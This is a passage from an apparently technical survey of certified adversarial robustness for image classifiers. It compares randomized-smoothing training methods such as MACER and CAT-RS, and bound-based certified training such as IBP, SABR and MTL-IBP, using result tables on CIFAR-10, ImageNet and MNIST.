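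Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, which gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. Raising $\epsilon$ in SmoothAdv lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. Zhai and colleagues found SmoothAdv much slower than Gaussian augmentation, taking 83 hours rather than 1.3 to train a CIFAR-10 network on one graphics processor.

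### MACER's loss

MACER, Zhai and colleagues' own method, puts the certified radius into the loss and needs no attack. An image can fail to be certified at a target radius $\epsilon$ in two ways: the label is wrong, or it is right but the radius $R$ is too small. The loss has one term for each:

$$-\log \hat{z}_y \;+\; \lambda \max\{\epsilon + \tilde{\epsilon} - R,\; 0\} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{label correct}].$$

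Here $\hat{z}_y$ is the average probability of the right label over $k$ noisy copies, $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is a positive buffer and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second term is a hinge that falls linearly as the radius grows and is zero once the radius reaches $\epsilon + \tilde{\epsilon}$. If $\lambda$ is at least $1/\tilde{\epsilon}$, the hinge is at least 1 for every correctly classified image with a radius below $\epsilon$, so the loss summed over all images is at least the number of these images. A misclassified image has only the cross-entropy term.

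The radius used for certification depends on a count of votes. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no vote, so the count has a slope of zero and gives gradient descent no direction. Zhai and colleagues therefore replace the vote shares with average probabilities:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{z}_y) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\max_{k \neq y} \hat{z}_k\Big)\right).$$

If the averages are exact, this soft radius is a valid certificate for a classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. The final certification goes back to counting votes, which gives larger radii.

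Average probabilities can differ greatly from vote shares. Suppose there are two labels and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. That label wins every vote, so the true $p_A$ is 1, but the soft radius is only $0.25\sigma$. Jeong and Shin criticise both MACER and SmoothAdv for using average probabilities in place of vote shares, because a network does not need high confidence to have a large certified radius. MACER reduces the problem by multiplying the network's scores by a factor $\beta = 16$ before converting them to probabilities. The 0.6 then becomes 0.998, and the soft radius grows to $2.96\sigma$.

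Large radii create another difficulty, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ has no upper limit. It is 5.7 at $p = 0.9$, 37.5 at 0.99 and 297 at 0.999. The hinge keeps it finite by switching off the radius term above a fixed value. Write $\xi$ for the bracket in the formula for $\tilde{R}$ and $\gamma$ for $2(\epsilon + \tilde{\epsilon})/\sigma$. The loss is then

$$-\log \hat{z}_y + \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\{\gamma - \xi,\; 0\} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{label correct}].$$

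Zhai and colleagues set $\gamma = 8$, so the hinge loss becomes zero at a soft radius of $4\sigma$, just above the maximum of $3.81\sigma$ that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies. With two labels, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at that point is large but finite, about 7,500.

The next table gives the loss for two labels with $\sigma = 0.5$, $\lambda = 4$ and $\gamma = 8$, using the same probability in both terms for simplicity. The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as that probability rises.

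| Average probability of the right label | Cross-entropy | Radius term | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (misclassified) | 0.92 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 7.49 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 5.44 | 12.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.35 | 76 |
| 0.99997 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

The misclassified image has the lowest loss of the first four, so misclassifying a fragile image would lower the total. Gradient descent cannot make use of this directly, because it follows slopes, which do not reflect the jump at one half. In every row, following the slope raises the probability of the right label. But the slope is steeper for images that the classifier already gets right, up to the cut-off. Part of this difference disappears inside the network, because a probability near 1 barely changes when the scores change.

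Zhai and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed. These are their results at $\sigma = 0.5$:

| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 21% | 2% | 0.515 |
| 1 | 68% | 33% | 7% | 0.662 |
| 2 | 70% | 36% | 9% | 0.709 |
| 4 | 66% | 37% | 12% | 0.726 |
| 8 | 62% | 37% | 13% | 0.700 |
| 16 | 60% | 36% | 14% | 0.711 |

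Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 increased the ACR by 38% without reducing clean accuracy. A further increase to 16 lowered clean accuracy by ten points and left the ACR almost unchanged, because the gains at large radii only offset the losses at small ones. The dip at $\lambda = 8$ suggests that chance alone can change these scores by 0.01 or 0.02.

The cut-off $\gamma$ also affects accuracy. With $\gamma = 2$, the radius term switches off at a soft radius of $\sigma$, or 0.5. In a separate series with $\lambda = 12$, training with $\gamma = 2$ gave 70% clean accuracy and certified 23% of images at radius 1.0. Raising $\gamma$ to 8 lowered clean accuracy to 60% but raised the certified share to 38%.

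### Three methods that target the network's confidence

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, start from the observation that $p_A$ is 1 if the network gives the same output on every noisy copy. They average the network's probabilities over the copies to get $\hat{F}$, and add a penalty for copies that differ from this average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \left[-\log F_y(x+\delta_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k \hat{F}_k \log F_k(x + \delta_i)\right].$$

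The penalty has two parts. One measures how far the predictions for the noisy copies are from their average, and the other measures how undecided that average is. Suppose there are two labels and two copies. If the correct label gets a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other, the penalty is 0.73 before weighting. It falls to 0.61 if the probability is 0.7 on both copies, and to 0.06 if it is 0.99 on both. The penalty doesn't depend on which label is correct, so it is also 0.06 if the correct label gets 0.01 on both copies, and only the first term of the loss discourages such a consistent mistake.

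The method worked with only two noisy copies of each image, and it needs no adversarial attack during training. Jeong and Shin also added the penalty to SmoothAdv, and the average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.785 to 0.799.

*SmoothMix* (2021) addresses overconfidence away from the training image $x$. It attacks the smoothed classifier, with no limit on the distance from $x$, to find an image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier may label wrongly with high confidence. It then trains on blends of $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, with target probabilities that become more equal across labels as the blend approaches $\tilde{x}$. A weight $\eta$ balances the loss on these blends against the Gaussian loss. An optional variant replaces the original image with the result of the first attack step, which increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

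*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) introduces CAT-RS, which uses the network's confidence under noise to separate easy images from hard ones and applies a different loss to each group. The method also replaces some noise samples with more damaging ones nearby. The reported improvement was largest at $\sigma = 1.0$, where confidence tends to vary most between images.

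### The six methods compared on CIFAR-10

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, certified all six methods with the same procedure, using 100,000 noisy copies and $\alpha = 0.001$. They used the original researchers' trained networks where available and retrained the others. Their Gaussian baseline used four noisy copies of each training image, which they describe as standard for the newer methods. Each cell gives the ACR, then clean accuracy.

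| Method | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.486, 81.3% | 0.562, 68.7% | 0.534, 51.5% |
| MACER | 0.529, 78.7% | 0.680, 64.7% | 0.760, 39.5% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544, 73.4% | 0.684, 65.3% | 0.790, 43.7% |
| Consistency | 0.547, 75.8% | 0.716, 64.1% | 0.757, 45.7% |
| SmoothMix | 0.543, 77.1% | 0.738, 60.6% | 0.788, 42.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.562, 76.3% | 0.757, 62.3% | 0.815, 43.2% |

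At every noise level, all five newer methods had a higher ACR and lower clean accuracy than the Gaussian baseline. At $\sigma = 0.5$, CAT-RS raised the ACR by 35% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. At $\sigma = 1.0$, MACER raised the ACR by 42% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Among the newer methods, a higher ACR did not always come with lower clean accuracy. CAT-RS had a higher ACR than SmoothMix at all three noise levels, and its clean accuracy was similar or higher at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1.0 and less than a point lower at 0.25.

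The certified accuracies at $\sigma = 0.5$ show where the curves cross:

| Radius | Gaussian | MACER | SmoothAdv | Consistency | SmoothMix | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.1% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 23.7% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 37.6% | 38.5% |
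| 1.5 | 9.4% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 27.1% |

Interpolating linearly between the listed radii, the newer methods overtake the Gaussian baseline at radii between about 0.24 and 0.35. At $\sigma = 0.25$ they overtake it between 0.15 and 0.29, and at $\sigma = 1.0$ between 0.40 and 0.62.

Because the ACR is the area under the curve, a small gain over a wide range of radii can outweigh a large loss over a narrow one. At $\sigma = 1.0$, MACER's curve starts 12 points below the Gaussian one and crosses it at a radius of about 0.61. MACER loses about 0.04 in area before the crossing and gains about 0.26 after it. Roughly 0.09 of the gain comes from radii above 2.5, where the Gaussian baseline certifies at most 2.3% of images and MACER at most 13.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to training that favours easy images over hard ones.

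A user who cares about small radii would not choose $\sigma = 1.0$ in the first place. The next comparison therefore gives each method its best noise level at each radius:

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% | 14.2% |

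CAT-RS certifies more images at every listed radius above zero, and more than twice as many at radii of 1.5 and above. Letting the user choose $\sigma$ therefore removes much of the loss at small radii seen in the fixed-$\sigma$ comparison, but clean accuracy is still 5 points lower.

### Why the 2020 comparison showed no loss

Zhai and colleagues originally reported more favourable results for MACER. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the ACR rose from 0.416 for Cohen and colleagues' classifier to 0.556 for MACER, and clean accuracy rose from 75% to 81%. Sun and colleagues' Gaussian baseline has a clean accuracy of 81.3% at the same noise level, so most of the accuracy gain may not come from the radius term.

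Zhai and colleagues' other experiments help to separate the causes. All results below are for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Training | Noisy copies per image | Epochs | Clean accuracy | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 150 | 75% | 0.416 |
| MACER without radius term | 16 | 440 | 82% | 0.488 |
| MACER | 16 | 440 | 81% | 0.556 |
| MACER, shorter training | 16 | 150 | 76% | 0.531 |
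| MACER, one copy | 1 | 440 | 77% | 0.448 |
| Gaussian, Sun and colleagues | 4 | 150 | 81.3% | 0.486 |

Even without the radius term, more copies and longer training raised clean accuracy from 75% to 82% and the ACR from 0.416 to 0.488. Adding the radius term raised the ACR by another 0.068 and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. So about half of the reported ACR gain, and all of the accuracy gain, came from changes that could also have been made to the baseline.

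The number of copies probably matters more than the number of epochs for the Gaussian baseline, because Sun and colleagues reached 81.3% in 150 epochs with four copies. But four copies also mean four times as many noisy images, so a run with one copy and 600 epochs would show which matters. For MACER itself, shorter training reduced clean accuracy by 5 points. MACER without its radius term also differs slightly from Gaussian augmentation, since it takes the logarithm of the average probability instead of averaging the logarithms.

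The correction is much smaller at $\sigma = 0.5$. The ACR rose from 0.491 for Cohen and colleagues' classifier to 0.515 without the radius term and 0.726 with it, so the radius term accounts for 90% of the gain. Clean accuracy was 65% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier, 69% without the radius term and 66% with it. Adding the term therefore lowered accuracy by three points, a drop that does not show up in a comparison with Cohen and colleagues' weaker classifier.

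Different test images may explain some of the remaining differences. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set, while Zhai and colleagues do not say how many images they used. Sun and colleagues' figures for MACER are lower than Zhai and colleagues' at all three noise levels, by 1.3 to 5.5 points of clean accuracy and by 0.027 to 0.046 in ACR. Different test images or retraining could have caused this. Sun and colleagues independently obtained the jump from 75% to about 81%, so a different test subset cannot explain all of it.

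The 2025 comparison also has a baseline problem. At $\sigma = 0.5$, Sun and colleagues list one Gaussian classifier with 68.7% clean accuracy and an ACR of 0.562 in their main table, and another with 65.7% and 0.525 in a table that tests parts of their own method. The clean accuracy of CAT-RS is 6.4 points lower than that of the first classifier, but only 3.4 points lower than that of the second. The ACR gap of 0.037 between the two classifiers is unlikely to be due to chance, since three runs of their own method at this noise level had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

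In 2020, Zhai and colleagues had already reported a loss of accuracy on MNIST as well as CIFAR-10. At $\sigma = 1.0$ on MNIST, MACER raised the ACR from 1.417 to 1.520 while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 89%.

### The same methods on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues' ImageNet comparison has fewer methods, all with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. At $\sigma = 0.5$, SmoothMix raised the ACR from 0.733 to 0.846 and lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 54.6%. The curves cross below a radius of 0.5, where SmoothMix certified 50.0% of images and the Gaussian baseline 45.8%. At $\sigma = 1.0$ the results were:

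| Method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.875 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 12.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1.040 | 40.3% | 37.0% | 34.0% | 26.9% | 19.7% |
| Consistency | 0.982 | 41.6% | 37.4% | 32.6% | 24.2% | 17.4% |
| SmoothMix | 1.047 | 39.6% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 26.2% | 20.4% |
| CAT-RS | 1.071 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 26.8% | 20.2% |

CAT-RS had the highest ACR and the same clean accuracy as the Gaussian baseline, and it certified more images at every radius above zero. This is the clearest case of a larger average radius without any measured loss of accuracy. However, every percentage in these two rows is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be for 500 test images, the number that Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues used. With so few images, the true clean accuracies could easily differ by a few points.

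This comparison doesn't include MACER. In Zhai and colleagues' own ImageNet results, MACER raised the ACR (from 0.720 to 0.831 at $\sigma = 0.5$) and clean accuracy (from 57% to 64%). But MACER used 120 training epochs and two noisy copies per image, while the baseline used 90 epochs and one copy. Without an ImageNet run at $\lambda = 0$, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the radius term.

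### Changing the base classifier

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so researchers can also increase the certified radius by improving that classifier. Horváth and others (2022) used an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks so that the result varies less under noise.

A simple model shows how this can help. Suppose the margin on noisy copies of an image follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The right label then wins with probability $\Phi(\mu/s)$, which gives a radius of $\sigma\mu/s$. If $k$ networks have the same $\mu$ and $s$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to

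$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k}}.$$

With ten networks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls by 26% and the radius grows by 35%. For an image with $p_A = 0.9$, $p_A$ rises to 0.96. If the right label wins only 40% of the votes on an image, its share falls to 37% and the image stays misclassified. In this model the ensemble enlarges every certified radius without changing any decision, so clean accuracy stays the same. However, every certificate and prediction requires ten times as many network passes.

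Extra training data helped mainly at small radii. Salman and colleagues trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10, and also added unlabelled images. Doing both raised their best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% at a radius of 0.25, but left it at 18% at a radius of 2.0.

Denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before labelling it. It treats the denoiser and the labelling network together as the base classifier, so the certificate covers both, and the labelling network can be one trained on ordinary images. Carlini and others (2023) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Sun and colleagues later tested this design on ImageNet in their work on dual smoothing, using a 552-million-parameter denoiser and BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier. They compared it with their own method and Multiscale (Jeong and Shin, 2024), both of which choose between noise levels. Multiscale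 takes the largest noise level that yields a certificate. The table adds three of the ResNet-50 classifiers for reference.

| Base classifier | $\sigma$ | Noisy copies | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Gaussian | 0.5 | 100,000 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, SmoothMix | 0.5 | 100,000 | 54.6% | 50.0% | 43.4% | 37.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, CAT-RS | 1.0 | 100,000 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
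| Denoiser and BEiT | 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoiser and BEiT | 1.0 | 10,000 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 10,000 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the denoiser and BEiT had clean accuracy 17 points higher than the Gaussian ResNet-50 and also certified more images at every radius up to 1.5. The area under their curve up to that radius is about 0.86, compared with 0.63 for Gaussian augmentation and 0.70 for SmoothMix. A better base classifier can therefore raise both the average radius and clean accuracy. It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the denoising, because the two networks have more than 30 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50.

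SmoothMix still certified more images at a radius of 1.5, but it used ten times as many noisy copies per image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, certifying that radius allows at most three misses in 10,000 copies, or about 100 in 100,000, so the larger sample tolerates a miss rate more than three times as high.

The budget explains much less of the difference on CIFAR-10, because a radius of 2.0 at $\sigma = 1.0$ is far below the largest that 10,000 copies can certify. At that radius, the denoising classifier, built from a ready-made denoiser and classifier, certified 4.9% of images, compared with 6.0% for Gaussian augmentation and 19.3% for CAT-RS, which trains for the radius. The denoising classifier's clean accuracy was 48.0%, higher than the 43.2% of CAT-RS.

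## Training experiments with bounds computed from the weights

Training for smoothing makes the base classifier steadier under noise, while certified training aims to make the network itself easy to prove robust. Certified training puts one of the bounds from the section on network weights into the loss, and gradient descent changes the weights so that the proof succeeds more often. The resulting networks have certificates that ordinary networks lack, but they misclassify many more clean images.

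### Replacing the worst loss by a bound

Robust training would ideally minimise the worst loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of each training image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \text{loss}(x + \delta, y).$$

Finding this maximum is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point an attack finds, which never exceeds the maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound on the maximum, which it gets by applying the cross-entropy to a lower bound on the right label's score and upper bounds on the other labels' scores. With two labels and a lower bound $\underline{m}$ on the margin, the result is $\log(1 + e^{-\underline{m}})$.

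For the two-unit network from the section on weight-based bounds, at the origin with $\epsilon = 0.8$, the true worst margin is 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.60. Interval propagation gives a worst margin of $-0.6$ and a loss of 1.04. The network is robust at this point, but the loss from interval propagation is the same as for a misclassified image with a margin of $-0.6$.

Gowal and others introduced interval training, or IBP, in 2018. Their loss mixes the clean loss with the certified one:

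$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{cert}}.$$

Training needs to start gently because intervals grow quickly. Suppose a unit sums 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 or $-0.03$. If the inputs have random signs and a size of about 1, the sum also has a size of about 1. But if each input can vary by $\delta$, the interval has to cover the case where all 1,000 changes push the sum the same way, which changes it by $30\delta$. Gowal and others therefore used a ramp-up of hundreds of epochs, in which they raised $\epsilon$ from zero to its final value and lowered $\kappa$ from 1 to 0. In 2021, Shi and others shortened the ramp-up with a special initialisation, a new penalty term and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

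CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the inner layers and a linear relaxation only for the output. A second weight, $\beta$, can shift the loss from this tighter bound back to plain interval bounds during the ramp-up.

SABR trains with bounds that are not sound for the full ball. It uses an attack to find a damaging point in the ball, then propagates intervals only for a small box near that point, with sides $\tau$ times as long as the full ball's. In the two-unit example, an attack can find the point $(0, 0.8)$. With $\tau = 1/4$ and the box shifted to stay inside the ball, $x_1$ ranges from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ and $x_2$ from $0.4$ to $0.8$. The interval margin is then 0 and the loss is 0.69, much closer to the true loss of 0.60.

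MTL-IBP mixes the losses instead:

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{cert}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the example has a loss of 0.64. Since neither SABR nor MTL-IBP trains on a valid upper bound, a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

| Method | Source of the robust loss | Change that favours clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals over the whole ball | Raise $\kappa$ |
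| CROWN-IBP | Intervals inside, linear relaxation at the output | Raise $\kappa$ |
| SABR | Intervals over a small box near an attack point | Lower $\tau$ |
| MTL-IBP | Intervals over the whole ball, plus an attack | Lower $\alpha$ |

SABR and MTL-IBP become adversarial training when $\tau$ or $\alpha$ is small enough. Training for a larger radius than the one used in testing usually shifts a network in the other direction, towards certified accuracy.

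### What a loose bound costs

Training with a loose bound can damage a classifier. Suppose the second unit of the example has an adjustable weight $b$, so that the margin is $1 + \text{relu}(x_1) - b\,\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$. The interval bound at the origin is $1 - 2b\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, the proof fails at $b = 1$ and succeeds at $b = 1/2$, so training lowers $b$. Suppose another image, at $(0, 1.8)$, belongs to the rival label. Its margin is $-0.8$ at $b = 1$, which is correct, but $0.1$ at $b = 1/2$, which is wrong. An exact bound would have certified the first image without any change to $b$.

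In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer network with many methods in one code base, so their results give a rough estimate of the loss of clean accuracy on real images. These are their CIFAR-10 results for two $\ell_\infty$ radii. Ordinary training gave 91.3% clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Survived attack | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Survived attack | Certified |
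|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

At 2/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and MTL-IBP lowered it by 12.4. At 8/255, the drops were 12.6 and 37.0 points. Most of the accuracy lost in certified training therefore comes from making the network one that a verifier can handle, rather than from making it resist attacks. This split is approximate, because an attack underestimates the worst-case loss and adversarial training may therefore enforce too little robustness.

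The zeros for adversarial training are based on only the first ten images, none of which Mao and colleagues' verifier certified within 1,000 seconds each. Up to 72.4% of the test images may still be robust at 2/255. Compared with the adversarially trained network, MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy from about zero to 64.4%, but the share of images that survived attack fell by almost five points. The gain seems to have come from tighter bounds, since the figures don't show that the decision boundary moved away from the images.

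The IBP bound restricts the network partly by switching off units, because a unit that stays inactive throughout the ball adds nothing to the width of the intervals. But the number of inactive units is a poor measure of how much the bound harms the network. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more units than IBP and still had higher clean and certified accuracy.

Mao and colleagues also measured "propagation tightness", the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the interval box. They computed it with a local linear approximation of the network. A value near 1 means that training has constrained the weights so that the interval box is almost as small as possible. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had values close to 0, so constraining the weights less worked better, and the verifier could compensate for the loose intervals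 afterwards. At large radii the values were much higher, and networks with similar values differed widely in certified accuracy.

The failures also overlap across training methods. Mao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks for radius 0.3, each with a different method. For 452 of the 10,000 test images, none of the networks had a certificate. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been close to zero. Some images seem to be hard for every method, and a better bound may not be enough to certify them.

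### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with tighter bounds usually doesn't produce better networks, although it should if loose bounds reduce accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a small MNIST network with each of five relaxations and certified each resulting network at radius 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To compare tightness, they also applied all five relaxations to one ordinarily trained network and measured the area under each certified-accuracy curve.

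| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP, without the return to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture, and was 0.7 points behind the best in the sixth.

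The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is in the training. hBox uses intervals only for uncertain ReLUs and keeps exact linear formulas for everything else. For any weights, it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best weights for IBP, but gradient descent fails to find them.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. The first is discontinuity, which a network with a single weight $w$ illustrates. Its input $x$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, and its output is $1 + \text{relu}(x + w)$. For $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN chooses the lower line of the ReLU by comparing the two ends of its input range. For $w \leq 0$ it chooses the flat line, and the bound is 1. For $w > 0$ it chooses the line $x + w$, and the bound is $w$. As $w$ rises past zero,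 the bound drops abruptly from 1 to 0. The slope on either side doesn't reflect this drop, so a gradient step can carry the weight across it.

The other property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If the first layer's weights shift by a step $\delta$ along the gradient, the interval bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$. The Fast-Lin and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials, because the slope $u/(u-l)$ of each upper line depends on the weights, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, Jovanović and colleagues give an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

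The table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the five relaxations differ in too many ways. An experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing because it varies tightness and continuity separately. They first widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount before every ReLU, which makes the bound looser but keeps it continuous. Widening by 1 lowered certified accuracy to 80.0%, and widening by 3 lowered it to 45.4%. They then tested a version that is tighter, because it widens the intervals by at most the same amount, but has jumps. With a maximum widening of 1 and jumps at every whole number, this version reached 81.8%. With a jump at every thousandth, it fell to 57.0%, and the results varied widely between runs. Tighter bounds therefore help as long as the loss stays smooth enough to optimize.

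Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations have had limited success. Jovanović and colleagues built a series of variants, but removing the jumps from a relaxation often made it looser or more sensitive, and none of the variants beat IBP. Another approach, *Gaussian loss smoothing*, averages the loss over random changes to the weights, which turns a jump into a slope. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the goal as a loss that is both tight and smooth. In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues still called intervals the most effective approximation for training.

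The full CROWN-IBP method avoids part of the problem by returning to intervals during the ramp-up, and it can outperform IBP. SABR and MTL-IBP keep the intervals, which give a smooth loss, and reduce the excess penalty in other ways. The best compromise seems to depend on the radius. In CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that keeping a large share of the tighter bound until the end worked well at radius 2/255, but at 8/255 that share had to fall to nearly zero.

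### Comparing whole fronts instead of single networks

Every method has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method partly compares the settings researchers chose. Poor tuning also distorts these comparisons. When Mao and colleagues tuned all methods and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, IBP improved along with the newer methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP left 8.2% more images uncertified than the best newer method in previously published results, but only 2.5% more after the corrections.

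Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network in the search beat on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. For each of the four methods in the table of settings, an automatic search tried 100 configurations with three random seeds each, varying the learning rate, the ramp-up length, the training radius and the method's own settings together. Exact verification of each method's 300 networks would have taken too long, so the search used quick bounds. α,β-CROWN then certified the most promising networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

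The next table shows one network per method from these fronts. Kaulen and colleagues chose these networks for comparison with Mao and colleagues' results. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2%, 56.0% | 51.0%, 35.4% | 32.1%, 21.6% |
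| CROWN-IBP | 76.3%, 60.9% | 52.5%, 34.4% | 30.8%, 22.2% |
| SABR | 80.2%, 64.4% | 56.1%, 34.3% | 42.1%, 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9%, 64.5% | 54.2%, 35.3% | 39.8%, 30.7% |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained the most on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues got 8.7 points more clean accuracy from it than Mao and colleagues did in their benchmark, and 3.8 points more certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead over it shrank from 11.2 to 3.5 points of clean accuracy, and from 7.3 to 3.6 points of certified accuracy. Tuning may not explain all of this, because Mao and colleagues used a version of CROWN-IBP that bounds the loss directly and needs less compute, while Kaulen and colleagues used the full version on CIFAR-10 because it worked better. The two groups also used different verifiers.

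On Tiny ImageNet, better tuning helped the newer methods most, so it doesn't always favour the older ones. SABR's clean accuracy rose from 30.6% to 42.1%, and its certified accuracy rose from 21.0% to 27.4%.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has improved little. Shi and others' version of IBP reached 35.0% in 2021, and none of the later results that Kaulen and colleagues list exceeds 35.5%. Clean accuracy rose from 48.9% for that early IBP network to 54.2% for the MTL-IBP network in the table. But a tuned IBP network reached 52.6% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy, so most of this improvement didn't require a new method. All four methods contributed networks to the combined front.

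The fronts also show how much clean accuracy falls as certified accuracy rises. At 2/255, one SABR network had 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy, while the one in the table had 80.2% and 64.4%. A researcher who reported only certified accuracy would choose the network in the table, although it gains only 0.3 points of certified accuracy and loses 1.8 points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet the trade-off was more even, and SABR could gain 1.4 points of certified accuracy while losing 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

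Earlier researchers had dropped the gradual change of $\kappa$ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues' analysis of the search suggests this was a mistake, because IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when more of their training went to the clean loss.

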